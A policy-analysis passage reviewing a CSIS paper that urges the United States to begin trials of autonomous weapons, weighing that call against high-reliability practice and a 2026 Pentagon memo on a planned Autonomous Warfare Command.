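*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the United States should start experimenting with autonomous weapons now: "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Russia is learning from each engagement in Ukraine, and American forces cannot match that by deliberating. Remote control also takes many people, since one small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs a team of three to six. Crewed aircraft put more lives at risk. After an F-15E went down over Iran in April, the search for its two crew members involved 155 aircraft.

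These are serious drawbacks, and any decision to wait should account for them. A military that delays a useful weapon may lose soldiers whom the weapon would have saved. It is less clear how far ahead Russia is. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone as able to find and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says at one point that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

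Much of the CSIS programme fits high-reliability theory. It calls for early trials in exercises, in places the United States controls, where crews could make mistakes without killing anyone. It also calls for analysis after each mission and regular study of where the systems fail. The disagreement is about when a system should move from exercises to war. A fast schedule of trials can make the system safer, but a fixed date for using it in war can cut those trials short.

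The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could organise such trials. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that planners want the services to create careers in robotics. Long careers in one specialty would help, as they did on the carriers. The memo's mission statement emphasises rapid production, low cost and combat power, and does not mention safety.
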